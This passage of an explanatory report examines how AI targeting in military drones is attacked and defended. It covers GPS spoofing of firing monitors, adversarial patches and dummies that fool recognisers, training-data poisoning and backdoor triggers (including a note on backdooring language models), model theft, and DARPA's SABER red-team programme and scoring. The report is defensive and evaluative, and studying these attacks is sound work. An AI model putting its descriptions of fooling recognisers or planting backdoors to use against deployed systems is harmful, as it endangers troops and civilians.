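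The most important part of that model is the weapon's own position. If a spoofer shifts the satellite reading by 500 metres, as in the grain lorry example, a monitor that relies on the same reading will permit the strike. The monitor needs a second estimate of position, perhaps from the drone's speed and compass heading since launch.

Suppose this estimate drifts by up to 2 per cent of the distance flown. After ten kilometres it could be 200 metres out, so a disagreement of 500 metres is a clear warning. After 40 kilometres it could be 800 metres out, and the monitor couldn't distinguish a 500-metre disagreement caused by spoofing from ordinary drift. It would then have to block some legitimate strikes or let some spoofed ones through.

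The monitor can't stop a mistake that falls within its limits. If a tractor is in the permitted area and the recogniser misidentifies it as a carrier, the monitor will let the weapon fire unless an operator has to approve the target and refuses.

### When the link goes dead

The monitor also needs a rule for what to do if the operator's signal disappears, and somebody has to choose it before launch.

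If the weapon aborts by landing or crashing on empty ground, a jammer can stop every weapon in range, and the enemy may recover some of them intact. If it returns home, a spoofer can falsify the location it steers towards, and the enemy may be able to follow it to the launch site. The Ukrainian unit that kept drones circling by switching its jammer on and off exploited a rule of this kind. A drone that kept going once it had turned for home would avoid this, but a brief loss of signal would then end its mission. If the weapon continues its mission, jamming won't stop it, but its owner can't stop it either while the link is jammed.

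The rule for what the weapon does when it loses its link can change during the flight. Before anyone has approved a target, the weapon could wait a few seconds for the signal and then return to base. After approval, it could continue, but only within the monitor's area and time limit. The enemy may read the rule from a captured drone and learn when jamming is most useful, so the rule shouldn't depend on secrecy.

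### From research to weapons in service

HACMS ended in 2017, and most weapons still don't use its methods. Several later DARPA programmes have tried to make them easier to adopt. One of these, Assured Micropatching, repairs old software whose source code no longer exists. Under that programme, the Army protected an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, in 2024. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) says that even a red team that had hacked the vehicle couldn't make it do anything its operator hadn't approved. The three writers work with DARPA and argue for wider use of its tools, and they give no details of the test.

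PROVERS, a 42-month programme, aims to let ordinary engineers use formal methods, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*. In one early result, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing software for a team of surveillance drones, unmodified, in an isolated partition on seL4. The test was a simulation connected to real hardware, not a flight. It shows that engineers can isolate old software without rewriting it, though any flaws in that software remain.

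Isolating software components from each other could also speed up repairs. If a proof shows that the camera software can't affect the flight controls, engineers shouldn't have to retest the flight controls after every camera update. ABB, which makes control systems for power grids and transport, is evaluating seL4 partly for this reason, according to the seL4 Foundation.

In *Provable Security*, a set of Pentagon slides, Shull (2026) counts more than 20 transfers of DARPA's tools to military programmes but doesn't name them. He blames the slow spread on a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much, and a lack of clear policy. He proposes a ladder of five levels, so that a programme could start with an automatic map of its software and a description of every valid input, and go on to full proofs only where it needs them.

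The most important test for armed drones is still under way. In June 2025 the Air Force announced that it would try the tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, the first of four such projects. Engineers will analyse past versions of the drone's software to see whether the tools find more flaws than conventional testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force chose the Reaper partly because the technical barriers were lower. A good result might therefore not carry over to more difficult weapons. The four projects will run until 2028, according to Shull.

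Mills and colleagues report a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. That may be reasonable for coding errors, but GAO's testers also got in with default passwords and went unnoticed because nobody read the logs. Proofs about code would not have prevented either failure. Kathleen Fisher, who by 2025 ran the DARPA office responsible for the tools, makes a more modest claim. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a skilled, well-resourced adversary "can probably still break in" but would find it much harder.

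AI may reduce the need for experts. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, used a language model to turn written requirements into formal specifications and code, which conventional software then checked. The model failed to complete a single block of the specification in 33 minutes without special guidance, but it completed every task when given rules drawn from worked examples. They tested it on an infant incubator, a standard teaching example that is far simpler than a weapon. The checker can show that the code matches the specification, but it could still miss a mistake in the specification itself, as happened with the HACMS geofence.

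### Should a cheap drone have all this?

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is buying small attack drones much faster than researchers have traditionally proved software correct. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the program tested 23 models in its second competition and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. A contest for "bomber" drones was due to start the next month, and the third main competition about six months after the second. By comparison, the HACMS team needed 16 months to deliver its first protected quadcopter.

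Leaving out some protection can be reasonable, because an attack drone may fly only once, for less than an hour, and jamming is a much more common threat than hacking. A sealed case or an extra chip also adds weight that could have gone to the battery or warhead. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system built on seL4, argues in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts that security is an economic matter and that the aim is to make an attack so costly that adversaries go elsewhere.

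Suppose an army has $60 million and an unprotected drone costs $1,000. It can buy 60,000 of them, or about 54,500 if protection adds $100 to each. Protection leaves the army with more working drones only if it saves more than one in 11 from hackers.

But some protection costs almost nothing per drone. Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years, and anyone can now use it under an open-source licence. If signature checks, separate keys and a firing monitor cost $1.2 million to develop and then run on the drones' existing computers, the army can still buy 58,800 drones. The protection now has to save only one drone in 50. The calculation also treats a hacked drone as merely lost, though a drone that an enemy turns on the army's own troops would do far more harm. A flaw in shared software could affect the whole fleet at once.

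An army could therefore leave out the sealed case and accept that the enemy will sometimes read a recogniser, especially if the army replaces the model every few weeks. Saving money on the keys would be much riskier, because a captured drone can give the enemy a way into the network behind it. The drone's keys should let it report a detection but not log in to the command system.

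## How can the recogniser be hardened?

A printed pattern or a good dummy can fool a weapon's recogniser even when the weapon has secure links and a proven flight computer. Engineers can train the recogniser on pictures altered to fool it, remove suspicious parts of each picture, compare data from two sensors, or program the weapon not to attack doubtful targets. Some of these methods helped a great deal in tests in 2025 and 2026, but none stopped every attack. Many older defences failed once an attacker knew how they worked.

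### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers attack the recogniser while it is learning and teach it the right labels for the attacked pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set this out as a contest between an attacker and a learner. In the notation used earlier, the learner looks for the numbers θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

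the average, over all training pictures, of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

"Max" means that, for each picture x, the attacker finds the change δ that raises the loss most. The learner then adjusts θ to reduce that loss, and the attacker starts again on the adjusted model. If the attacker takes ten steps per picture, training needs about 11 times as much computation as usual.

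The method also makes the recogniser somewhat less accurate on untouched pictures. The recogniser has to give the same label to every picture within ε of each example, so it can't rely on faint details that an attacker could change, even where those details would help.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, Alhajjar (2022) recommended adversarial training so that a model would still recognise objects such as a stop sign with stickers on it. Later tests show that this works much better against attacks included in the training than against others. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, a study funded by the European Defence Fund, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) retrained the public detector YOLOv3 on attacked photographs of everyday objects. One attack, EBAD, makes the detector mislabel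 objects. Another, OSFD, disrupts both the labels and the boxes around the objects. The table gives the detector's average precision.

| Pictures used for retraining | No attack | Under EBAD | Under OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| EBAD | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| Three-quarters OSFD, one-quarter EBAD | 73.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

The mixture lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points and protected against both attacks. But the team knew which attacks the detector would face when it chose the mixture, and an army wouldn't. The team also prepared the attacked pictures in advance, so the learner was never trained on new attacks against its adjusted model, as it would be in the full contest.

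The choice of detector mattered too. OSFD cut the precision of a newer detector called DINO by 15 to 40 per cent, and the precision of six others by 67 to 99 per cent. DINO is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Nobody had computed the attacks on DINO itself, so an attacker with a copy might lower its precision further. The study also did not test patches, and *Vision Transformers* (2025), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, found that patches computed on older designs also work against transformers.

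### Training against patches

Engineers can use patches in adversarial training instead of faint changes to the whole picture. *PBCAT* (2025) combines the two and reports that the detector then also resists patterns that cover a large area, even though its training included none. *PBCAT* used MS COCO, a public collection of several hundred thousand pictures, for training, but an army may have only a few hundred labelled pictures from the place where it will fight.

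*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 780 overhead pictures of a side street. Standard adversarial training was unstable with so little data and gave bad results throughout. The paper's own method trains the detector without simulating an attacker. It blacks out everything except the cars, so the detector can't rely on the background, and puts patches of random colours on the cars, so the detector learns that a car with a patch is still a car. The last stage of training brings back ordinary pictures, because otherwise the detector reports too many cars that aren't there.

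The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present, where 0.50 is the usual threshold.

| Test | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch computed on the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Patch computed on the defended detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The figure of 0.62 slightly overstates how well ARMOR resists attack. When the researchers varied the attack, the best version reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold. That is still well above 0.14, but they tried only a handful of variations, and a determined enemy would try more. The printed patch was also easier to defend against, because it was computed without knowledge of the defence.

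Motion blur is a bigger problem for a weapon. On blurred pictures without a patch, ARMOR's confidence dropped to 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining. A fast drone would face this loss of confidence on every flight, even when no one attacked it. ARMOR did better on video from a drone moving over a car park, with a confidence of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.71 under an attack that took the defence into account.

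### A guarantee, but not against patches

Test results can't rule out a stronger attack, but randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee against small changes to a picture. The computer makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the recogniser on all of them and takes the most common label. A small change by an attacker can alter the label on only some of the copies, so the most common label stays the same if its majority is large enough.

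The size of the change it can withstand is called the certified radius:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

- σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
- p₁ is the probability of the most common label under noise, and p₂ that of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and the recogniser labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "armoured carrier" and 10 per cent "tractor". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change smaller than that can alter the label. (In practice the computer estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error.)

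The distance between the original image and the altered one is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The carrier beside the barn covered 525 pixels. Changing each of them by 0.028, or seven of the 255 steps between black and white, gives a distance of 0.028 × √525, or about 0.64. The guarantee would therefore cover the attack in the earlier example, which changed each pixel by a single step.

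But turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white already moves the picture a distance of 1. A patch that did this to 100 pixels would move it 10, and with the same probabilities the noise would have to be 7.8, almost eight times the whole range from black to white. No recogniser would find a carrier in such a picture, so the probabilities would no longer hold, and the guarantee that depends on them would fail.

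The test by Wang and colleagues supports this. Under smoothing, confidence fell from 0.91 on clean pictures to 0.46 when a car carried a patch of random colours, even though the patch was not an attack. They also call the method impractical because it needs thousands of runs for each frame. At 30 frames a second, even 1,000 runs per frame would require a drone's small computer to do 30,000 runs a second.

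The guarantee also covers only whether a label can change. If the recogniser confidently calls a tractor a carrier, smoothing certifies the mistake.

### Finding and removing patches

Another approach is to find the patch and blank it out before the picture reaches the recogniser. The software may look for unusually busy texture, an area that doesn't match its surroundings, or anything that a model trained on ordinary pictures can't reproduce.

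Defences of this general kind have a poor history. An attacker who knows the defence can treat it and the recogniser as one model and compute a pattern that gets past both. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the calculation that attackers use to improve a pattern, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more, whose inventors had tried to test them against attackers who knew the defence. Those studies mostly concerned small changes to stored pictures, but defences against patches can fail in the same way.

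*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of defences against patches. It tests 11 defences on pictures of people, using 13 kinds of attack and 11 detectors. Without a defence, patches left average precision at 31 per cent. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76 per cent, but in their worst cases it was 56, 41 and 47 per cent respectively.

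NutNet is also much faster than PAD. It took about 70 milliseconds per picture, so it could handle roughly every second frame from a camera that records 30 a second. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, in which time a drone at 100 kilometres an hour flies more than 800 metres.

Attackers who took the defences into account got past many of them. PAD held up, which the researchers attributed to its complexity making it hard to calculate how to improve a pattern against it. That is weak reassurance, because the defences broken in 2018 had seemed strong for much the same reason.

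PAD also did badly on overhead pictures of cars. Wang and colleagues beat it with patches that were not designed to defeat it, and detection confidence dropped from 0.94 to 0.30 or less. They suggest that smooth patches look too normal for PAD to detect, while building sites and other clutter look like patches. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD found them but sometimes misidentified people as patches and blanked them out too. In a weapon, that error would hide the target, which is what the enemy wants.

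Some patch defences come with a guarantee. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the picture with different parts blanked out, so that at least one copy should be free of the patch. The guarantee holds only if the defender correctly assumes the number and maximum size of the patches, and an enemy can exceed either limit. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of patches. Against a single patch, ObjectSeeker reached 69 per cent precision, while NutNet, which has no guarantee, reached 87 per cent.

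### What the GARD programme produced

DARPA ran a programme on these defences, called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). In its budget papers, DARPA called existing techniques "brittle" because they concentrated on individual attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD was meant to find defences that work against whole classes of attack.

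The GARD programme's lasting public results are mostly tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual test range called Armory, a software library of attacks and defences, photographs of printed patches, and practice defences that Google researchers built for self-study. DARPA (2021) says that Armory lets researchers try their defences against known attacks and then vary the scenario. This makes results easier to repeat and compare. But a defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a new attack designed to defeat it.

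Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools. He gave no measurements, and DARPA's summary of the programme contains no scores. In at least one evaluation, GARD pasted patches digitally into scenes from a driving simulator, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). Such scenes differ greatly from a drone's view of a battlefield. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when it was winding down.

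### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 per cent of carriers and mistake 10 per cent of other objects for carriers. They examine 1,000 objects that aren't carriers. The last column shows what happens if the enemy makes 50 of those objects into decoys that always fool both sensors. Apart from the decoys, the two sensors' errors are independent.

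| Rule for reporting a carrier | Carriers missed | False reports without decoys | False reports with 50 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 100 | 145 |
| Both must agree | 19% | 10 | 60 |
| Either is enough | 1% | 190 | 230 |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false reports from 100 to 10, because they make the same mistake only one time in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). The 50 decoys then raise the total to 60, so they account for five of every six false reports. The rule also nearly doubles the share of real carriers missed.

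Combining a camera with radar also forces a choice between resisting decoys and resisting patches. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss 90 per cent of carriers, while the radar still detects 90 per cent. If both sensors must agree, the weapon reports only 9 per cent of carriers (0.1 × 0.9). If either is enough, it reports 91 per cent. Requiring agreement works better against decoys, however, so an enemy who knows which rule the weapon uses can choose the attack it handles worse. Sending every disagreement to a person avoids the choice, as long as somebody has time to look.

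A test by the Dutch research organisation TNO suggests that the same computed pattern seldom fools two kinds of camera. In 2024 van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, laid a faint pattern over every frame of film showing tanks, other military vehicles and two civilian ones at distances of one to 4.5 kilometres. In daytime infrared, the pattern cut average precision from 62 to 2 per cent, even though they had computed it on two of the nine vehicles and tested it on the other seven.

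The pattern computed for the ordinary camera cut that camera's precision by 75 per cent but infrared precision by only 7 per cent in daytime and 2 per cent at night. The pattern computed for daytime infrared cut the ordinary camera's precision by 29 per cent. Each camera had its own trained detector, so part of the difference may come from the detectors rather than the sensors.

The team did not test any defence or combine the cameras. The attack also needed access to the video stream. An intruder with access to both streams could put a different pattern on each, so a second sensor would add little protection. From outside the system, the more serious threat is still a good dummy, which can fool every sensor at once.

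### Keeping poison out of the training data

None of this helps much if somebody has corrupted the recogniser during its training. The cheapest precaution is a record of where each picture came from, who labelled it and who has handled it since, digitally signed so that nobody can change it undetected. If a labelling firm turns out to be dishonest, engineers can then remove every picture it labelled and retrain the recogniser. Records can't show that a picture is harmless, though, because a drone may take a genuine photograph of a vehicle that the enemy has marked with a trigger.

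Engineers can therefore also screen the pictures. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), another TNO study, trained a model to compress ordinary photographs and rebuild them. The model rebuilds a strange patch badly, so a large error in one small area is a sign of tampering. The method rated a poisoned picture as more suspicious than a clean one 94 per cent of the time for military and civilian vehicles, and 97 per cent for one set of everyday photographs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It barely beat guessing on the smallest patches, and the team doubts that it would work on poison that doesn't involve a patch.

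Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when poisoned pictures are rare. Suppose an archive of 100,000 pictures contains 250 poisoned ones, and the screen misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It catches 238 of the poisoned pictures, misses the other 12, and wrongly flags 4,988 clean ones. A person then has to check more than 5,000 pictures, of which only one in 22 is poisoned. That takes a few days and is probably worth it.

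It is unclear whether 12 would matter. To poison their vehicle detector, Liezenga and colleagues had to tamper with 30 to 40 per cent of the training pictures, and even then the trigger worked at most 52 per cent of the time. The detector also became visibly worse on clean pictures, which an ordinary test would reveal. With 20 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the trigger worked no more than 10 per cent of the time. Planting a backdoor in language models took far less tampering, as about 250 documents were enough. But the researchers tried only one method of attack on a small dataset, and they expect that subtler methods already used on image classifiers could be adapted to detectors.

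A buyer who receives only a finished model has no training pictures to screen, but two published methods use the model itself to check whether a picture contains a trigger. TRACE varies the background and looks at whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It scored between 77 and 94 per cent, depending on the detector and the pictures, on a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent. Detector Cleanse was right 83 per cent of the time at best. The TNO paper quotes both results from the original studies.

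These methods need an image containing the trigger, which the buyer may not have until the weapon encounters the trigger in the field. The TrojAI teams tried the harder task of finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger, with the mixed results described earlier. A clean scan is therefore modest evidence that a model is safe, and a buyer still has reason to ask where the model's training data came from.

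### When the weapon declines

A recogniser with only the labels "carrier", "tractor" and "lorry" has to divide its score among them, even if the object is a combine harvester. Engineers can add a separate measure of how much an object differs from everything in the training pictures, such as the rebuilding error used to screen training data. If the measure exceeds a chosen limit, the weapon labels the object "unknown" and doesn't attack it.

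Refusing to attack unfamiliar objects saves ammunition and protects people, because some civilian vehicles will always be missing from the training data. But it also gives the enemy an easy way to hide. The table uses invented numbers to show how many out of 100 objects of each kind a weapon might refuse to attack.

| Limit | Unfamiliar civilian vehicles | Ordinary carriers | Carriers covered in odd materials |
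|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50 | 2 | 30 |
| Strict | 95 | 15 | 80 |

Under the strict limit, a crew can save four carriers in five by making them look strange. They don't need to know the model, compute a pattern or make the carrier look like anything in particular. A patch that fails to fool the recogniser may still protect the carrier if it looks suspicious.

The enemy could also use the refusals to steer the weapon. If the real carriers look odd and the dummies look exactly like the training pictures, a weapon that refuses the carriers and keeps searching will pick a dummy. If there are no dummies, it may pick the nearest civilian vehicle that resembles a carrier.

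The best response to an unknown object is usually to get more information. A loitering drone can look again from another height or angle, where a net or pattern may be less effective, or send the picture to its operator. An enemy can jam the transmission, and a munition with ten seconds of flight left doesn't have time to do either. A surveillance drone can use a strict limit because a refusal only takes up an analyst's time. The owner of a munition without a link has to set the limit before launch, based on how many civilians are likely to be near the target and how many missed carriers they will accept.

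## How are these weapons tested against attack?

The Pentagon has a six-phase procedure for testing whether hackers can get into a weapon. In March 2025 DARPA said that no comparable procedure existed for the AI inside a weapon, and it set up the two-year SABER programme to develop one. SABER seems to have published no results by October 2026, and the Pentagon office meant to adopt its methods has lost most of its civilian posts.

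### From a shared search to a mock enemy

Bastian's slides list the six phases, the first two of which are done on paper. In the first, the weapon's developers work out what security it needs. In the second, they map the routes by which an attacker could reach it, such as radios and maintenance ports. In the third, testers and developers look for flaws together, and the testers can read the design documents and question the engineers. In the fourth, testers attack the weapon as an enemy would, while it is still in development and changes are fairly cheap.

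The last two phases repeat this pattern on the weapon as soldiers will use it. Testers and owners first search for flaws together. A red team then plays the enemy during a realistic mission to see whether the usual operators notice the attack and can still do their jobs. The Navy planned its two cyber tests of the LRASM missile in this order. The cooperative search comes first because, as GAO found, red teams with little time miss flaws.

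For AI, the slides show only three early steps, ending with an "isolated" search for flaws. Such a search usually means attacking a model on a laboratory computer with stored pictures. The slides show no later phase in which a red team attacks the whole weapon in the field. Bastian says the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, nowhere for them to practise, no adequate tools and no tested procedures.

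The slides were written to argue for a new programme. Bastian's call for proposals claims only that there was "no well-developed capability", which is easier to defend because the GARD programme had already produced tools for testing models. Companies also attack their own AI to test it, but Bastian told SIGNAL Media that they concentrate on language models rather than the older kinds of machine learning that armies build into vehicles and drones.

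### What SABER tests

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest physical, AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques can assess a battlefield system better than one without them. The team is meant to combine these techniques. It might break into a computer to copy a recogniser, use the copy to compute a patch, and place the patch where the drone will pass. In another example from the call for proposals, an intruder poisons the training data so that the model fails in one kind of terrain but still does well on test ranges.

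In DARPA's SABER programme, contractors supply the tools, a government team plans and carries out the attacks, and "blue teams" bring systems they have already built. The attackers start with no passwords, no pre-installed backdoors and no copy of the model. According to the programme's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the organisers will vary how much the attackers know, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The organisers also don't promise that a blue team will retrain on data the attackers have poisoned. These conditions are much closer to war than those of most published attacks.

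| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Self-driving ground vehicle | Helicopter-type drone |
| Likely sensors | Camera, thermal camera, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, perhaps a thermal camera |
| Measure of performance | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which sets a baseline score. The later experiments introduce new tools, and DARPA wants the team's score to rise 10, 20 and then 40 per cent above the baseline.

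This design is a weak test of the hypothesis. The attackers face the same kind of vehicle for nine months, so they would probably improve even with their old tools. A second red team with equal practice and no new tools would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice, but the plan doesn't include one.

SABER deliberately limits what it tests. An attacker may take over the vehicle's steering by corrupting its AI, but not by hacking the steering directly. SABER also excludes generative AI, attacks on command posts and the use of AI to speed up ordinary hacking. Contractors can assume that the vehicles and drones operate independently, so the exercises may not show how one drone's false target spreads to others. The ground exercise measures driving, so the drone's strike missions are the part most likely to test a target recogniser.

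Defence is also out of scope for SABER. The red team will tell the blue teams what it found, but nobody in SABER has the job of making the blue teams' systems more robust. In GAO's example, a programme office had fixed only one of 20 known flaws, which suggests that a report alone may not achieve much.

### A score for the attackers

DARPA measures the red team with one number:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

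- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance.
- T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of the attack, also from 0 to 1.
- The three θs are weights that add up to one and set how much each quantity counts.

Suppose an attack cuts a drone's performance to 0.4 of normal and has a time of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. With equal weights, the bottom of the fraction is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4, and the score is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Very different attacks can get the same score.

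| Attack | P | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Quick and cheap, with no effect | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Slow and expensive, stops every mission | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

A commander would worry most about the third attack, and its price wouldn't deter a hostile state with years to prepare. DARPA says the score is meant to show trade-offs rather than pick a single best attack. Different weights would give these three attacks different scores, but publishing P, T and C separately would be more useful.

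The score also treats all failed missions alike, so a drone that turns back counts the same as one that bombs a bus instead of its target. The formula doesn't include whether the operator noticed anything wrong, although DARPA says the exercises will look at how stealthy the attacks are.

Small gains may be due to chance. Suppose the drone normally completes every mission, and under attack it completes eight out of 20, so P is 0.4. If time and cost stay the same, a score 10 per cent higher requires P to fall to about 0.29, or roughly six out of 20, but chance alone typically shifts the count by about two. The final target of 40 per cent would mean about one completed mission, which would be much harder to attribute to chance.

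DARPA can change the weights between exercises and will set the scales for time and cost after each baseline, so a score for the ground vehicle won't be comparable with one for the drone. The slides also suggest using the inverse of the score as a rough measure of security risk. The inverse would be 0.4 in the example and would fall as attacks improved, so a lower figure would mean more danger.

### Contracts but no results

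At least three companies won SABER contracts in 2026. Lockheed Martin won up to $4.7 million on 1 February. BAE Systems received $3.9 million the same month to develop all four kinds of attack, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks.

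The Lockheed Martin contract drew 51 bids and runs until 31 January 2028, according to the contracts database HigherGov. If SABER's schedule started with that contract, the ground exercise began in June 2026 and the drone exercise will begin in March 2027. The red team may therefore already have its baseline.

Outsiders may never see the results of SABER's exercises. Participants need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. This secrecy is justified, since a detailed result would tell an enemy how to defeat a vehicle the Army may soon use. But it also means SABER could succeed without the public learning any more about how vulnerable these weapons are.

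ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* describes software that tries to steal an AI model, to help engineers see which designs and training methods best resist theft. This could show how much of a model a thief could extract from a captured drone or an exposed server, but not whether the thief could then fool a weapon in the field.

### What 300 passes prove

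If a weapon passes all of 300 trials chosen at random from the conditions it is likely to meet, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of passing every trial would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

The last column applies these limits to 60,000 drones, the number the Pentagon plans to buy from the winners of its recent competition.

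| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures still possible among 60,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |

With one failure, testers would need about 473 trials, instead of 300, to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent. Successive video frames are not, so testers need 300 separate missions rather than 300 frames from ten seconds of video. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* says that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible", so testers also use simulations. A simulator can run thousands of trials, but the results apply to the simulated world, which may leave out things that would confuse the recogniser in the real one.

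The Pentagon has agreed with a GAO recommendation that testers help plan weapon purchases, including their own access to each weapon's digital twin, a detailed simulated copy. Involving testers early is particularly useful for target-recognition software, because those who arrive late may find that the supplier controls the model and images they need.

Even 3,000 random trials without a failure are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform against an enemy, who doesn't choose conditions at random. Suppose a drone's recogniser fails only when low sun, a certain viewing angle and a certain kind of net occur together, which happens by accident in one engagement in 10,000. A set of 300 random trials would have a 97 per cent chance of missing this, and the testers would be right to say that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. But an enemy who discovers the combination can put up the nets and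 wait for evening, and the drone will then fail nearly every time.

A red team looks for such combinations deliberately and may find in a day what random trials would miss for years. But if it finds nothing, testers cannot calculate a failure rate from that result, because it depends on the team's skill and how long it had.

Two red teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and, if their training is similar, may miss the same difficult ones.

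### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The armed services run most operational tests of American weapons, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, oversees the tests of major weapons. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

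Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It projected savings of $300 million a year. In November he argued more broadly for changing how the Pentagon buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait years for a perfectly tested drone have to fight with something worse in the meantime, and a recogniser can go out of date while testers are still examining it.

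Critics reply that the office exists because the services had failed to test their own weapons adequately (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up deliveries but feared the loss of independent oversight. The order also ended the office's contractor support. Those contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO. This is a serious loss for AI testing, since few people know both machine learning and weapons.

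GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and had to oversee programmes outside their expertise. The office's list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancelled weapons.

GAO identified a risk that the cuts could let a faulty weapon reach troops, but it did not confirm a case of this happening. This is only mildly reassuring, because the people most likely to discover such a case have left.

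The effect on AI weapons is mixed. The office set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most others, but it closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and its staff reported gaps in electronic warfare. SABER combines all three subjects, and DARPA listed DOT&E first among the organisations it expects to take over SABER's methods. The list also includes the Army's simulation and training office and US Cyber Command, so the methods could remain in use without DOT&E, but neither organisation is as independent of the people who buy and use the weapons.

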